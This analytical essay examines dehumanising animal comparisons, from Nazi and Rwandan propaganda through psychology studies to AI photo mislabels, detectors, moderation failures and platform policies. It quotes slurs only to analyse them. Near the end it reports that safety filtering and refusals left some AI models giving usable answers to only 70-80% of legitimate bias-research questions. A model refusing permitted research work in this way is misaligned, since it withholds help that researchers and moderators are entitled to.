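In 2022, Landry, Orr and Mere analysed how Nazi propaganda from 1927 to 1945 described the minds of Jews. In the years before the Holocaust, the propaganda increasingly portrayed Jews as lacking human mental experiences. After the mass killing began, it portrayed them as more able to plan and act. The earlier trend would be expected if dehumanisation prepared the way for murder, while the later one fits Smith's picture of a monstrous enemy better than a picture of vermin. The timing can't establish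 that the propaganda caused the killing, because the same regime directed both.

In discussing Rwanda, Manne draws on the philosopher Lynne Tirrell, who explains how an animal name can do more than describe someone. People often kill cockroaches and snakes, so the Hutu use of these names for Tutsi also suggested killing them. Tirrell contrasts these names with "sausage face", an insult some children made up during a game. It is rude, but it isn't tied to a history of oppression and doesn't suggest doing anything to the target.

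The United Nations tribunal for Rwanda had to decide whether such language was a crime. In 2003 it convicted two founders of the radio station RTLM and the editor of the newspaper *Kangura*. The appeal judges overturned some of the convictions in 2007. They accepted that RTLM's broadcasts before the genocide began in April 1994 had stirred up ethnic hatred, but found no proof that they had directly called for genocide, as some later broadcasts had. Incitement to genocide is a crime even if nobody acts on it, so a conviction for it does not by itself prove that the words led to killings.

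The history establishes what certain comparisons mean, such as an ape label on a Black person's portrait. They carry that meaning because the words accompanied the oppression, whether or not they helped cause it. Predicting that a new comparison will make violence more likely requires evidence that such words change how people behave.

### Effects on how people treat others

Over describes two findings from experiments that Goff, Eberhardt and two colleagues published in 2008. White participants associated African Americans with apes in implicit association tests, which do not ask people for their opinions. Participants who had first encountered words related to apes were also more likely to condone police violence against a Black suspect, but not against a white one. If the words had merely put participants in an aggressive mood, they should have affected judgements of the white suspect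 too.

Over argues that associating two things differs from thinking them alike. A rat can learn that a grey square means food is coming, but it doesn't try to eat the square. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues reply that an association can bring ideas of violence and low intelligence to mind whether or not anyone believes in the likeness. Their reply seems more relevant to a man whom the police are beating. The method is a greater worry, because psychologists have failed to repeat many experiments from that period in which a few words were supposed to change people's judgements. This result needs independent repetition before it counts as strong evidence.

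The "Ascent of Man" scale, an ape-to-human slider that Kteily and his co-workers published in 2015, measures how human a group already seems to people. Across seven studies in three countries, its ratings predicted hostility beyond what prejudice explained, and they were more closely tied to support for hierarchy than subtler measures of dehumanisation were. Unlike subtle dehumanisation, the blatant kind that the scale measures also rose immediately after real violence between groups.

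*The Enemy as Animal* reports surveys of 521 Israelis and 354 Palestinians during the 2014 Gaza war. Both sides blatantly dehumanised each other to an extreme and similar degree, so the attitude is not limited to the stronger side. These surveys link dehumanising views with hostility, but they do not show that hearing a comparison causes either. Dehumanising views also rose after violent incidents, which suggests that violence can produce them.

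The strongest evidence that dehumanisation can increase support for violence comes from Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025), in *The uniquely powerful impact of explicit, blatant dehumanization*. They first combined existing studies, with 128,022 participants in all, to separate the effect of dehumanisation from that of dislike. They then surveyed 3,773 people about conflicts in the United States, between Russia and Ukraine, between Israelis and the Palestinian diaspora, and in India. Dehumanisation was a particularly strong predictor of support for violence, and respondents often meant it literally. In a final experiment with 753 Americans, they found that dehumanisation could itself increase this support.

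These results are evidence against Over's suspicion that dehumanisation is just another name for dislike. They also support Smith, who had complained that researchers almost never ask participants whether they mean their answers literally. But supporting violence in a questionnaire is very different from committing it, and the experiment does not show that a label or a cartoon is enough to make someone regard a group as less than human.

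Participants in Enock and Over's experiment read quotations, which is closer to how people encounter these comparisons in practice. The animal words made participants more willing to endorse harm but didn't make the party seem less human, so the premise about exposure doesn't depend on Smith's theory.

The comparison may also provoke hostility from its targets. In Landry, Ihm and Schooler's *Hated but still human* (2020), people who believed another group dehumanised their own responded with more hostility than people who believed it merely disliked them. A video likening Black people to monkeys, with thousands of approving comments, gives Black viewers good reason to believe that others dehumanise them. They have less reason to believe this when a photo in a private album is wrongly tagged, unless they take the tag as a sign of what the company thinks of them.

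### What a machine adds

One objection is that nobody expresses contempt when a photo app mistakes a person for a gorilla. Having your foot trodden on by accident may hurt as much as having it trodden on deliberately, but only the deliberate act is an insult. Smith's account supports this objection, because he denies that dehumanisation can be a mere oversight and defines it as an attitude, which an image tagger presumably doesn't have. By his definition, the app has made a mistake that looks like dehumanisation.

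One reply is that this definition suits the cases for which philosophers developed it. Killmister (2024), in *A Metaphysics of Dehumanization*, observes that much of the literature concentrates on the deliberate and brutal denigration of a despised minority. Someone studying why people commit genocide has to ask what the killers think, but someone studying a photo app can ask what a label does to the person in the picture. The label can humiliate her even though nobody chose it. People may also have been careless. If a company tests its software thoroughly on white faces and hardly at all on Black ones, the resulting error reflects whose dignity the company took care to protect.

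Some experimental evidence suggests that people don't treat all machine errors alike. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied gender stereotypes in image search. Their surveys showed that only some errors reflect stereotypes, and that people find some errors more harmful than others. They then showed participants, at random, errors that reinforced a stereotype, went against one or were unrelated to one. For example, wrongly returning an image of a woman for "oven" reinforces a stereotype, while wrongly returning one for "bookshelf" probably does not.

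Participants found errors that reinforced stereotypes more harmful, and the effect was stronger for women than for men. These errors were harmful even though nobody had chosen them as insults. Certain errors that went against a stereotype were more harmful to men, possibly because they threatened the men's sense of masculinity. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers can't decide which errors to fix only by how harmful people find them, since some of that harm may come from attachment to the stereotype itself.

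The same experiments count against the premise about exposure, because errors that reinforced stereotypes hardly changed participants' beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. This result might not apply to ape labels, because gender stereotypes are so familiar that one more example may have no effect, and an ape label is a much cruder insult. But these experiments used actual machine errors, unlike the experiments on ape words and invented parties. The present evidence that a demeaning mislabel harms the people it describes is clearer than the evidence that it changes onlookers' minds.

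Scale could make these outputs more harmful in two ways. A video on TikTok can reach millions of people, far more than an insult shouted on a bus. A fault in a model also affects every product that uses it. In *Speciesist bias in AI*, Hagendorff, Bossert and colleagues (2022) warn that many applications increasingly rely on a few large models, which makes any bias in those models more serious. Actual reach has varied, however, as the monkey videos had millions of views, while the documented mislabels mostly appeared in one person's account until journalists reported them.

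How much an output's apparent neutrality adds to the harm is harder to assess. In Smith's theory, people learn to doubt their own senses when an expert tells them to, so if users regard a model as an expert, its descriptions might carry more weight than a neighbour's remark. Few people would take a gorilla tag on a friend's face as expert opinion, because the mistake is so obvious. The danger seems greater when the user can't check the output, as with a caption read aloud to a blind user, or when it sounds reasonable, as with a fluent essay arguing that a certain people is backward.

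Over argues that listeners who repeatedly hear a group compared with an animal come to associate the two, and can then express that association in their own speech without noticing. A person who associates a group with apes might describe its members with words like "jungle" or "wild" and mean no harm. A language model that has learned from such writing can pass the association on to many more readers. A single wrong tag does little to reinforce the association. The news stories about Google's tag repeated the pairing far more often than the app did, although they did so to condemn it.

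### Contempt for animals

"Gorilla" is an insult only because people look down on gorillas. Some philosophers therefore object that the usual complaint about these labels does not challenge a second prejudice, speciesism, and may even depend on it. Speciesism is giving less weight to a being's interests merely because of its species.

Hagendorff and colleagues, including the philosopher Peter Singer, argue that animals who can suffer have interests, and that discounting those interests is as arbitrary as racism. They also cite research linking prejudice against ethnic groups with prejudice against animals in people who favour social hierarchies. They complain that developers try to remove bias against people from their systems but completely ignore bias against animals. On this view, a company that deletes the word "gorilla" to protect human dignity has accepted the ranking of humans above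 animals that made the word insulting.

Even if people ought to treat animals better, the label is still harmful, because the insult gets its force from how people treat animals now. Someone who thinks that rats deserve far more consideration can still object when a politician calls immigrants rats in a country where people poison rats. Manne takes roughly this position. She thinks people are quite wrong to regard humans as superior to other animals, but that the comparison is insulting because they regard humans this way.

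The results of Zhou and colleagues suggest that more respect for animals would not necessarily make people dehumanise one another less. A developer therefore can't count on better attitudes to gorillas to solve the problem of people being labelled as gorillas. This doesn't weaken the moral case for animals, which never depended on benefits to humans.

AI models mostly reproduce the ordinary view of animals. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models 1,003 statements in which a speaker treats animals as things to use, such as a remark about how soft a pigskin jacket is. On average, the models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist but only 34% as morally wrong. They classified the use of animals as wrong more often for fur (49%) than for meat (28%), much as Western societies do. The 34% figure doesn't measure accuracy, because people disagree about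 whether wearing leather is wrong. None of the statements compares a person with an animal, so the scores don't predict how readily a model would make such a comparison.

Jotautaitė and colleagues also tested how models value humans relative to animals by making them choose whom to save. The models more often saved one human than several animals. But when a human and an animal had equal mental capacities, the models showed no preference for either species, and when the animal was more capable, they tended to save the animal. The researchers tentatively suggest that the models weigh mental capacity more than species.

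A standard based on capacity alone would avoid speciesism, but it would rank some severely disabled people below some animals. Catel justified killing disabled children by claiming that they would never have reason or a soul. The people most at risk of being denied equal standing may therefore have good reason to want a rule that protects every human regardless of ability. Such a rule can coexist with much better treatment of animals.

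### Mislabels and deliberate comparisons

When a photo app tags a Black woman "gorilla", the premises about moral standing and history both hold. The label presents her as less than a person, and centuries of racist use make that meaning hard to miss, even though no one intended it. Neither premise applies strongly to a "bear" tag on a bearded man. For mislabels, no direct evidence supports the premise that exposure makes others treat people worse, and the closest experiment on machine errors found almost no change in attitudes or behaviour. People find errors that match a stereotype more harmful than other errors, but nobody has shown that a wrong tag gains authority because software produced it.

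More of the reasons for treating these outputs as especially harmful apply to a video that deliberately shows Black people as monkeys than to an accidental comparison. Such a video also expresses contempt, can reach millions of viewers, and resembles the insults that made people more willing to endorse harm in experiments. However, those experiments measured whether people approved of harm, not whether they went on to cause it.

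Comparisons that a language model makes unprompted are like mislabels in that nobody intends them, but a reader who comes across the text later may not know that a machine wrote it. A sentence calling a people vermin reads the same whether a person or a model wrote it, so the evidence about exposure to animal words probably applies to model-written sentences too.

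## Detecting and preventing dehumanising comparisons

### What a detector has to decide

A detector of dehumanising comparisons must determine whether a text refers to a group of people, whether it likens them to animals, and whether it makes the comparison itself or reports someone else's. Three sentences about an invented people, the delta families, show how a detector can get these wrong.

The sentence "The delta families are rats" is an easy case because the writer names the group, equates it with an animal and means it. A program that searches for a group's name near an animal's name will find this sentence.

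"I'm tired of hearing that the delta families are rats" contains the same words in the same order, so the program will flag it too, even though this writer mentions the comparison to object to it. Researchers call such replies to hateful speech "counter-speech". Quotation marks would make the difference clearer, but Gligorić and colleagues note that people often leave them out online.

A program that searches for animal names will miss "The delta families swarmed off the ferry" because the comparison is in the verb. "Swarmed" is a worn metaphor that is also used for shoppers at a sale, so whether it likens the families to insects may depend on whether the writer uses it for the other passengers too. A detector can't determine that from one sentence.

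Even identifying the target of a comparison can require outside knowledge. Engelmann and colleagues found a forum post that blamed "Newslime" for driving people out of California. Only a reader who knows that Gavin Newsom was the state's governor can tell that the writer is comparing a man to slime. A detector could miss a nickname for a whole people for the same reason.

### Scores on dehumanising text

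Engelmann and colleagues tried several detectors on their 918 labelled passages from film subtitles and political forums. The simplest combined a keyword search with a measure of how unpleasant the words in a passage are. The others were four versions of HateBERT, a language model trained on hateful posts. The team tuned one version on their own passages, while other researchers had tuned the other three to find offensive, abusive or hateful language in general.

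| Detector | Dehumanising texts among 100 flagged | Texts flagged among 100 dehumanising |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords and unpleasant words | 24 | 75 |
| HateBERT tuned on these passages | 65 | 55 |
| HateBERT tuned for offensive language | 35 | 76 |
| HateBERT tuned for abusive language | 48 | 53 |
| HateBERT tuned for hateful language | 58 | 18 |

The first column of numbers gives the detector's precision and the second its recall, both as percentages. With the keyword method (24% precision, 75% recall), a moderator who reads 100 flagged texts will find that 76 are not dehumanising. With the tuned HateBERT (65% precision, 55% recall), only 35 of the 100 are false alarms, but the detector misses 45 of every 100 dehumanising texts. The tuned HateBERT is the better choice for a platform that deletes whatever its software flags. If people check every flag, the version tuned for offensive language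 may suit them better, and it has higher precision and recall than the keyword method.

These scores don't measure animal comparisons alone, because the team's definition of dehumanisation also covers moral disgust, treating people as objects and harsh judgements of a group. The tuned HateBERT flagged one passage that likens ending a relationship to pulling off a leech, which insults an ex-partner rather than a group.

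The tuned model's scores may also be too high. Engelmann and colleagues used 90% of the labelled passages for tuning, which leaves about 92 for testing, but a single test with 92 or fewer dehumanising texts can't produce the published recall of 0.5462. They may have averaged several rounds of testing, or tested the model partly on passages used to tune it. The labels are also uncertain, because agreement between the two annotators was about 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the detectors' errors may therefore be cases on which people also disagree.

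Gligorić and colleagues measured how often automated systems misjudge counter-speech, using hateful statements and expert-written replies to them. OpenAI's GPT-4 mistook 20% of the replies for genuine uses of the hateful language and flagged 9% as hate speech. Perspective, a widely used service that scores comments, flagged 21% of the replies when set to look for attacks on identity, and missed 33% of the hateful statements. Explaining in the prompt the difference between using hateful language and mentioning it reduced the language models' errors. These models are now several generations old, so the rates are historical.

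### Metaphors for immigrants

Mendelsohn and Budak designed the detector in *When People are Floods* for sentences like the one about the ferry. It checks tweets for seven metaphors for immigrants, including animals, vermin, parasites and water, and adds together two scores for each metaphor.

For the first score, a language model lists the metaphorical words in a tweet. The program counts the words that belong to a concept, then adds one to the tweet's total word count and divides the first number by the natural logarithm of the second. A six-word tweet with one water metaphor, such as "flooding", therefore scores 1 / ln 7, or about 0.51, for water. The second score is the cosine similarity between the tweet's embedding and the average embedding of short example sentences, such as "they flood in". Mendelsohn and Budak used sentences because the bare word "water" also matched tweets about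 migrants literally crossing the sea.

Mendelsohn and Budak tested the detector on 1,600 tweets, each judged by about eight online workers. The workers agreed with one another much less (0.32) than the two researchers had in a pilot (0.67). The best versions of the detector used GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o and scored 0.75 and 0.73. The score is the chance that the detector ranks a tweet that at least 30% of workers found metaphorical above one that fewer did, so guessing would score 0.5. When they counted a tweet as metaphorical only if 70% of workers did, both versions scored about 0.84. The detector is evidently better at metaphors that most people notice, which probably don't include "swarmed". These scores also cover all seven concepts together.

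The detector does not distinguish between using a dehumanising metaphor and reporting someone else's use of it. Some of the highest-scoring tweets by liberals quoted and criticised politicians who had called immigrants rats. Another complained that the authorities hunted and caged migrants "like animals". Mendelsohn and Budak think that even sympathetic writers may reinforce such metaphors by repeating them, but they leave open whether quoting a metaphor to reject it does as much harm as using it. If it does, the detector would be a better measure of harm than it seems, though still a poor guide to whose posts a platform should remove.

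### Turning a theory into test patterns

Testers need written criteria to count animal comparisons. For *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, researchers had OpenAI's o3 model turn theories of hateful language into patterns with blanks. One pattern, which draws on Haslam's account of dehumanisation, covers any text that portrays a protected group as something subhuman, so testers don't have to list every possible insult. For each kind of subhuman thing, o3 supplied an example that fits the pattern and one that doesn't. "Rats spread disease", for instance, is a sentence about vermin that testers should not count.

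An expert reviewer gave these patterns 1 out of 5 for clarity, 2 for how easily a tester could turn them into measurements, and 3 for how finely they divide the subject. The reviewer found that definitions often did not match the lists that followed them. The dehumanisation pattern has this fault. It lists race, religion, nationality and sex or gender as the possible targets, but one of its examples is about gay people, so a tester following the list would have no category for that example. The pattern also has no rule for quotations.

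Two language models, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied three versions of the patterns to posts from the social network Gab. Their agreement was moderate, ranging from 0.59 to 0.68. The researchers did not test whether the patterns lead to more accurate labels, and the only expert who reviewed the hate patterns was a co-author. For now the patterns are a draft that people can correct, and the researchers present them that way.

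### Language models as judges

Agreement between two models is weak evidence that either is right, because models can share a bias. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models from nine organisations between January and March 2026. Törnberg gave the models short biographies that differed only in the person's first name, with yes-or-no questions about that person. Eighteen of the 19 labelled the person aggressive more often when the name was associated with Black people.

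The average difference was small, about 12 extra "yes" answers per 1,000, and was statistically significant for only one model. Many models differed in the same direction, which suggests a real pattern, but the 19 results aren't independent because the models were all given the same texts and had learned from similar data.

Dialect made a much larger difference. Törnberg wrote the same 20 messages in both standard American English and African American English. The models labelled the African American English versions toxic about 9 percentage points more often and angry about 15 points more often. A platform that used such a model to find hateful posts could therefore remove more posts by Black users, including complaints about being compared to animals. Törnberg did not test the models on identifying dehumanising comparisons, so the size of the bias in that task is unknown.

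*Lost in Moderation* (2025) reports an audit that sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They let through too much hate speech that named no group, and flagged too much counter-speech and too many reclaimed slurs.

### Monkey emojis on Facebook and Instagram

Two posts from May 2025 show how these weaknesses combine on a working platform. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, ruled on both in *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026). In one post, a Brazilian user captioned a film clip with a monkey emoji. The clip shows two men, labelled as the football clubs Barcelona and Real Madrid, fighting over a monkey, and on-screen text refers to young Brazilian players. In the other, someone replied to an Irish anti-racism video by looking forward to "glorious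 fun" in the street with "all the" monkeys, again using the emoji.

Neither post contains an animal's name or a word for Black people. Meta's software flagged both as possible violations, then classified the Brazilian post as acceptable and took no action on the Irish one because it could not confidently identify its language, which was English. Twelve people reported the Brazilian post and 62 reported the Irish one. Human reviewers left both up on appeal, and a routing fault had sent the Brazilian post to a reviewer who lacked expertise in Portuguese. Meta removed the posts only after the Board took up the cases.

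Meta told the Board that since January 2025 it has generally removed hateful posts only after a user or partner organisation reports them, and no longer because of automated detection alone. It also now uses language models to recheck posts, mainly those its other systems have flagged for removal. This should keep some harmless posts from being removed, but it can do little about a post like the Brazilian one, which the first system had let through.

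Banning the emoji would not be sensible. The Board looked at 150 of the most popular public posts that used it and found mostly videos of monkeys, memes and pranks. In posts about Black people, some users meant the emoji as an insult, others were describing racism, and some appeared to be Black people joking about themselves.

### Preventive measures

Developers can filter dehumanising comparisons out of the training data. A model never trained on text that calls a people vermin is less likely to generate such text, but there is little evidence that filtering works. Kanjula and colleagues, for instance, did not check whether removing toxic captions led to fewer insults.

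The tuned HateBERT flagged 8% of Engelmann and colleagues' 565,000 unlabelled passages, or about 45,000. If it performed as well on the unlabelled passages as on labelled ones, a developer who deleted everything it flagged would remove roughly 16,000 harmless passages and still miss nearly half of the dehumanising ones. Some of the deleted text would be counter-speech and history, from which a model could learn why such comparisons are insulting.

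**Redesigning the label set** takes little effort and can work very well when the right label is missing, as "child" was in OpenAI's first test of CLIP. It does little for people who already have suitable labels. Removing a label, as Google did with its words for apes, guarantees that the word never appears, but it also means that a search can't find gorillas. Neither adding nor removing labels applies to a model that writes its own sentences.

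**Refusal training.** Developers can train a model to decline requests for dehumanising comparisons. The AnimalFarm audit by Chu and colleagues suggests that safeguards can stop some pictures that make these comparisons, though outsiders can't tell how much of this effect is due to training and how much to separate filters.

Törnberg's results suggest that such training may mainly fix the biases people test for. All 19 models judged people with Arab names more employable than people with white names, the reverse of what studies of human employers have found. Törnberg thinks developers may have overcorrected a well-known bias that is easy to check. Yet 18 of the 19 models still rated Black people as less self-disciplined. Training could likewise stop a model from writing that people "are rats" without stopping it from writing that they "swarmed".

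Training and filters can also make a model less useful to people who study prejudice. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave usable answers to only 70% of the questions about names, and three Gemini models gave usable answers to between 75% and 80% of the questions about dialect. Törnberg attributes the gaps to safety filtering and refusals on questions about negative traits. A moderator who asks such a model whether posts are hateful might get no answer for the worst ones.

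An output filter is a separate program that checks each text or picture before the user sees it. It works with any model without retraining, but rare errors are hard to filter without also blocking many harmless answers. Suppose a chat service produces ten million answers, 1,000 of which contain a dehumanising comparison, and its filter catches 80% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. The filter blocks 800 bad answers and about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

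Dehumanising comparisons are even harder to detect in pictures than in text. The best detector in the AnimalFarm audit missed a quarter of the hateful images. Chu and colleagues dropped two commercial moderation services from the main test because the services had recognised none of the 30 original pictures of people.

**Editing internal features.** Researchers can find the parts of a model that encode an association and weaken them. Hu and colleagues reversed neurons in three models, which stopped the models from making their most common wrong guess about a patient's race, but stronger reversals damaged the models. Nobody appears to have tried this on animal comparisons. It is the least proven of these measures, and a neuron that encodes an insult may also encode facts the model needs.

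For a photo app, changing the labels is probably the best first step. For a chat model, it makes more sense to combine refusal training with an output filter, which can catch some of what the training missed. But neither will do much about comparisons that people barely notice, because the human judgements used to build and test them are least reliable for such comparisons.

### Over-blocking

A filter that blocks any text with the name of a people next to the name of an insect will also block a history lesson that quotes Hutu propaganda. One that relies on words such as "black", as the services in *Lost in Moderation* often did, could block zoology texts about species such as the black rat and the black howler monkey. There seem to be no published figures on how often filters block such text.

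There is better evidence on how filters treat what targets write themselves. *Lost in Moderation* found that the services flagged too much content related to Black, Jewish and Muslim people and to sexual and gender minorities. Much of the harm from a filter's errors therefore falls on the people it is supposed to protect. For example, a filter may remove a Black footballer's post showing the monkey emojis that strangers have sent him, but leave the strangers' posts up.

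Jokes at one's own expense are hard to classify, even for people. In about 0.5% of Engelmann and colleagues' passages, the writers dehumanised themselves, for instance by comparing themselves to animals, and the team labelled these "Not Sure". The Oversight Board could not verify that the users who joked about themselves with the monkey emoji were Black, and a filter cannot verify a user's race either.

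A chat model's filter has one advantage over a platform's moderators because it has access to the whole conversation. If a student pastes in a pamphlet and asks for a summary, the model can be expected to quote the pamphlet's insults. A developer could allow this and check only that the model names the source, which is a narrower test than searching for forbidden words.

### Company rules

Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, which covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has the most detailed rule on animal comparisons. It bars users from comparing people, on the basis of traits such as race, religion or disability, to insects, animals in general, or animals that a culture regards as inferior. Its examples include comparing Black people to apes, Jewish people to rats, Muslim people to pigs, and Mexican people to worms. The rule covers pictures as well as words. The Oversight Board had earlier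 found that the rule also protects groups that a post targets only implicitly, and asked Meta to make this explicit.

Meta rewrote its hate speech policy on 7 January 2025, according to *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025). The change log on Meta's page shows that the company kept its ban on comparing people to animals. It removed its bans on comparing people to faeces, filth and diseases, comparing women to household objects, and calling transgender people "it". The policy still forbids comparing Black people to farm equipment, which it now classes as a harmful stereotype.

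Oddly, the revision's ban on animal comparisons protects people on the basis of immigration status, but its milder ban on insults does not. The Intercept (2025), which obtained Meta's internal guidance, reports that users still may not call all Syrian refugees rodents, but may call immigrants filth. If Haslam and colleagues are right that comparisons to rats offend because they transfer disgust, Meta now permits a more direct way of transferring disgust than the one it forbids.

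YouTube's *Hate speech policy* is shorter and broader. It bars comparing people to animals, insects, pests, disease or "any other non-human entity" because they belong to a protected group, so it also covers comparisons to filth and household objects. Yet YouTube removed a much smaller share of the antisemitic posts in CyberWell's collection than Meta's platforms did.

Meta and YouTube both make exceptions. Meta allows some satire, and it lets users repeat hateful speech to condemn or report it, or use it about themselves, if their intention is clear. YouTube may allow educational, documentary, scientific or artistic material, but the context has to be in the video's own images or sound. YouTube could therefore remove a propaganda film uploaded by a teacher who explains it only in the description.

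AI developers write more general rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids using its products to promote hateful behaviour, or discrimination based on attributes such as race, religion, caste or disability. Its section on hateful behaviour does not mention comparing people to animals. A general rule can cover a comparison that nobody foresaw, such as one using a collectible doll, but users and testers will find it harder to know what is forbidden. The policy also governs what users do, so it doesn't address a model that likens a people to insects without being asked.

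OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) fits that case better because it describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, one of its rules is to avoid hateful content directed at protected groups. That rule appears to apply whether or not the user asked for the content.

### International law

In the emoji cases, Meta said that removing the posts was consistent with Article 20(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty. As the Oversight Board quotes it, the article prohibits advocating national, racial or religious hatred that "constitutes incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence". The treaty binds states, which must put the prohibition into their own laws, and does not directly regulate Meta or AI developers.

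The article doesn't mention animals, so it covers a comparison to an animal only if the comparison advocates hatred and amounts to incitement. An accidental "gorilla" tag doesn't advocate hatred, even if it deeply insults the person in the photograph. The Irish comment comes much closer to meeting these conditions, because its writer likened Black people to monkeys and looked forward to joining in harassing them.
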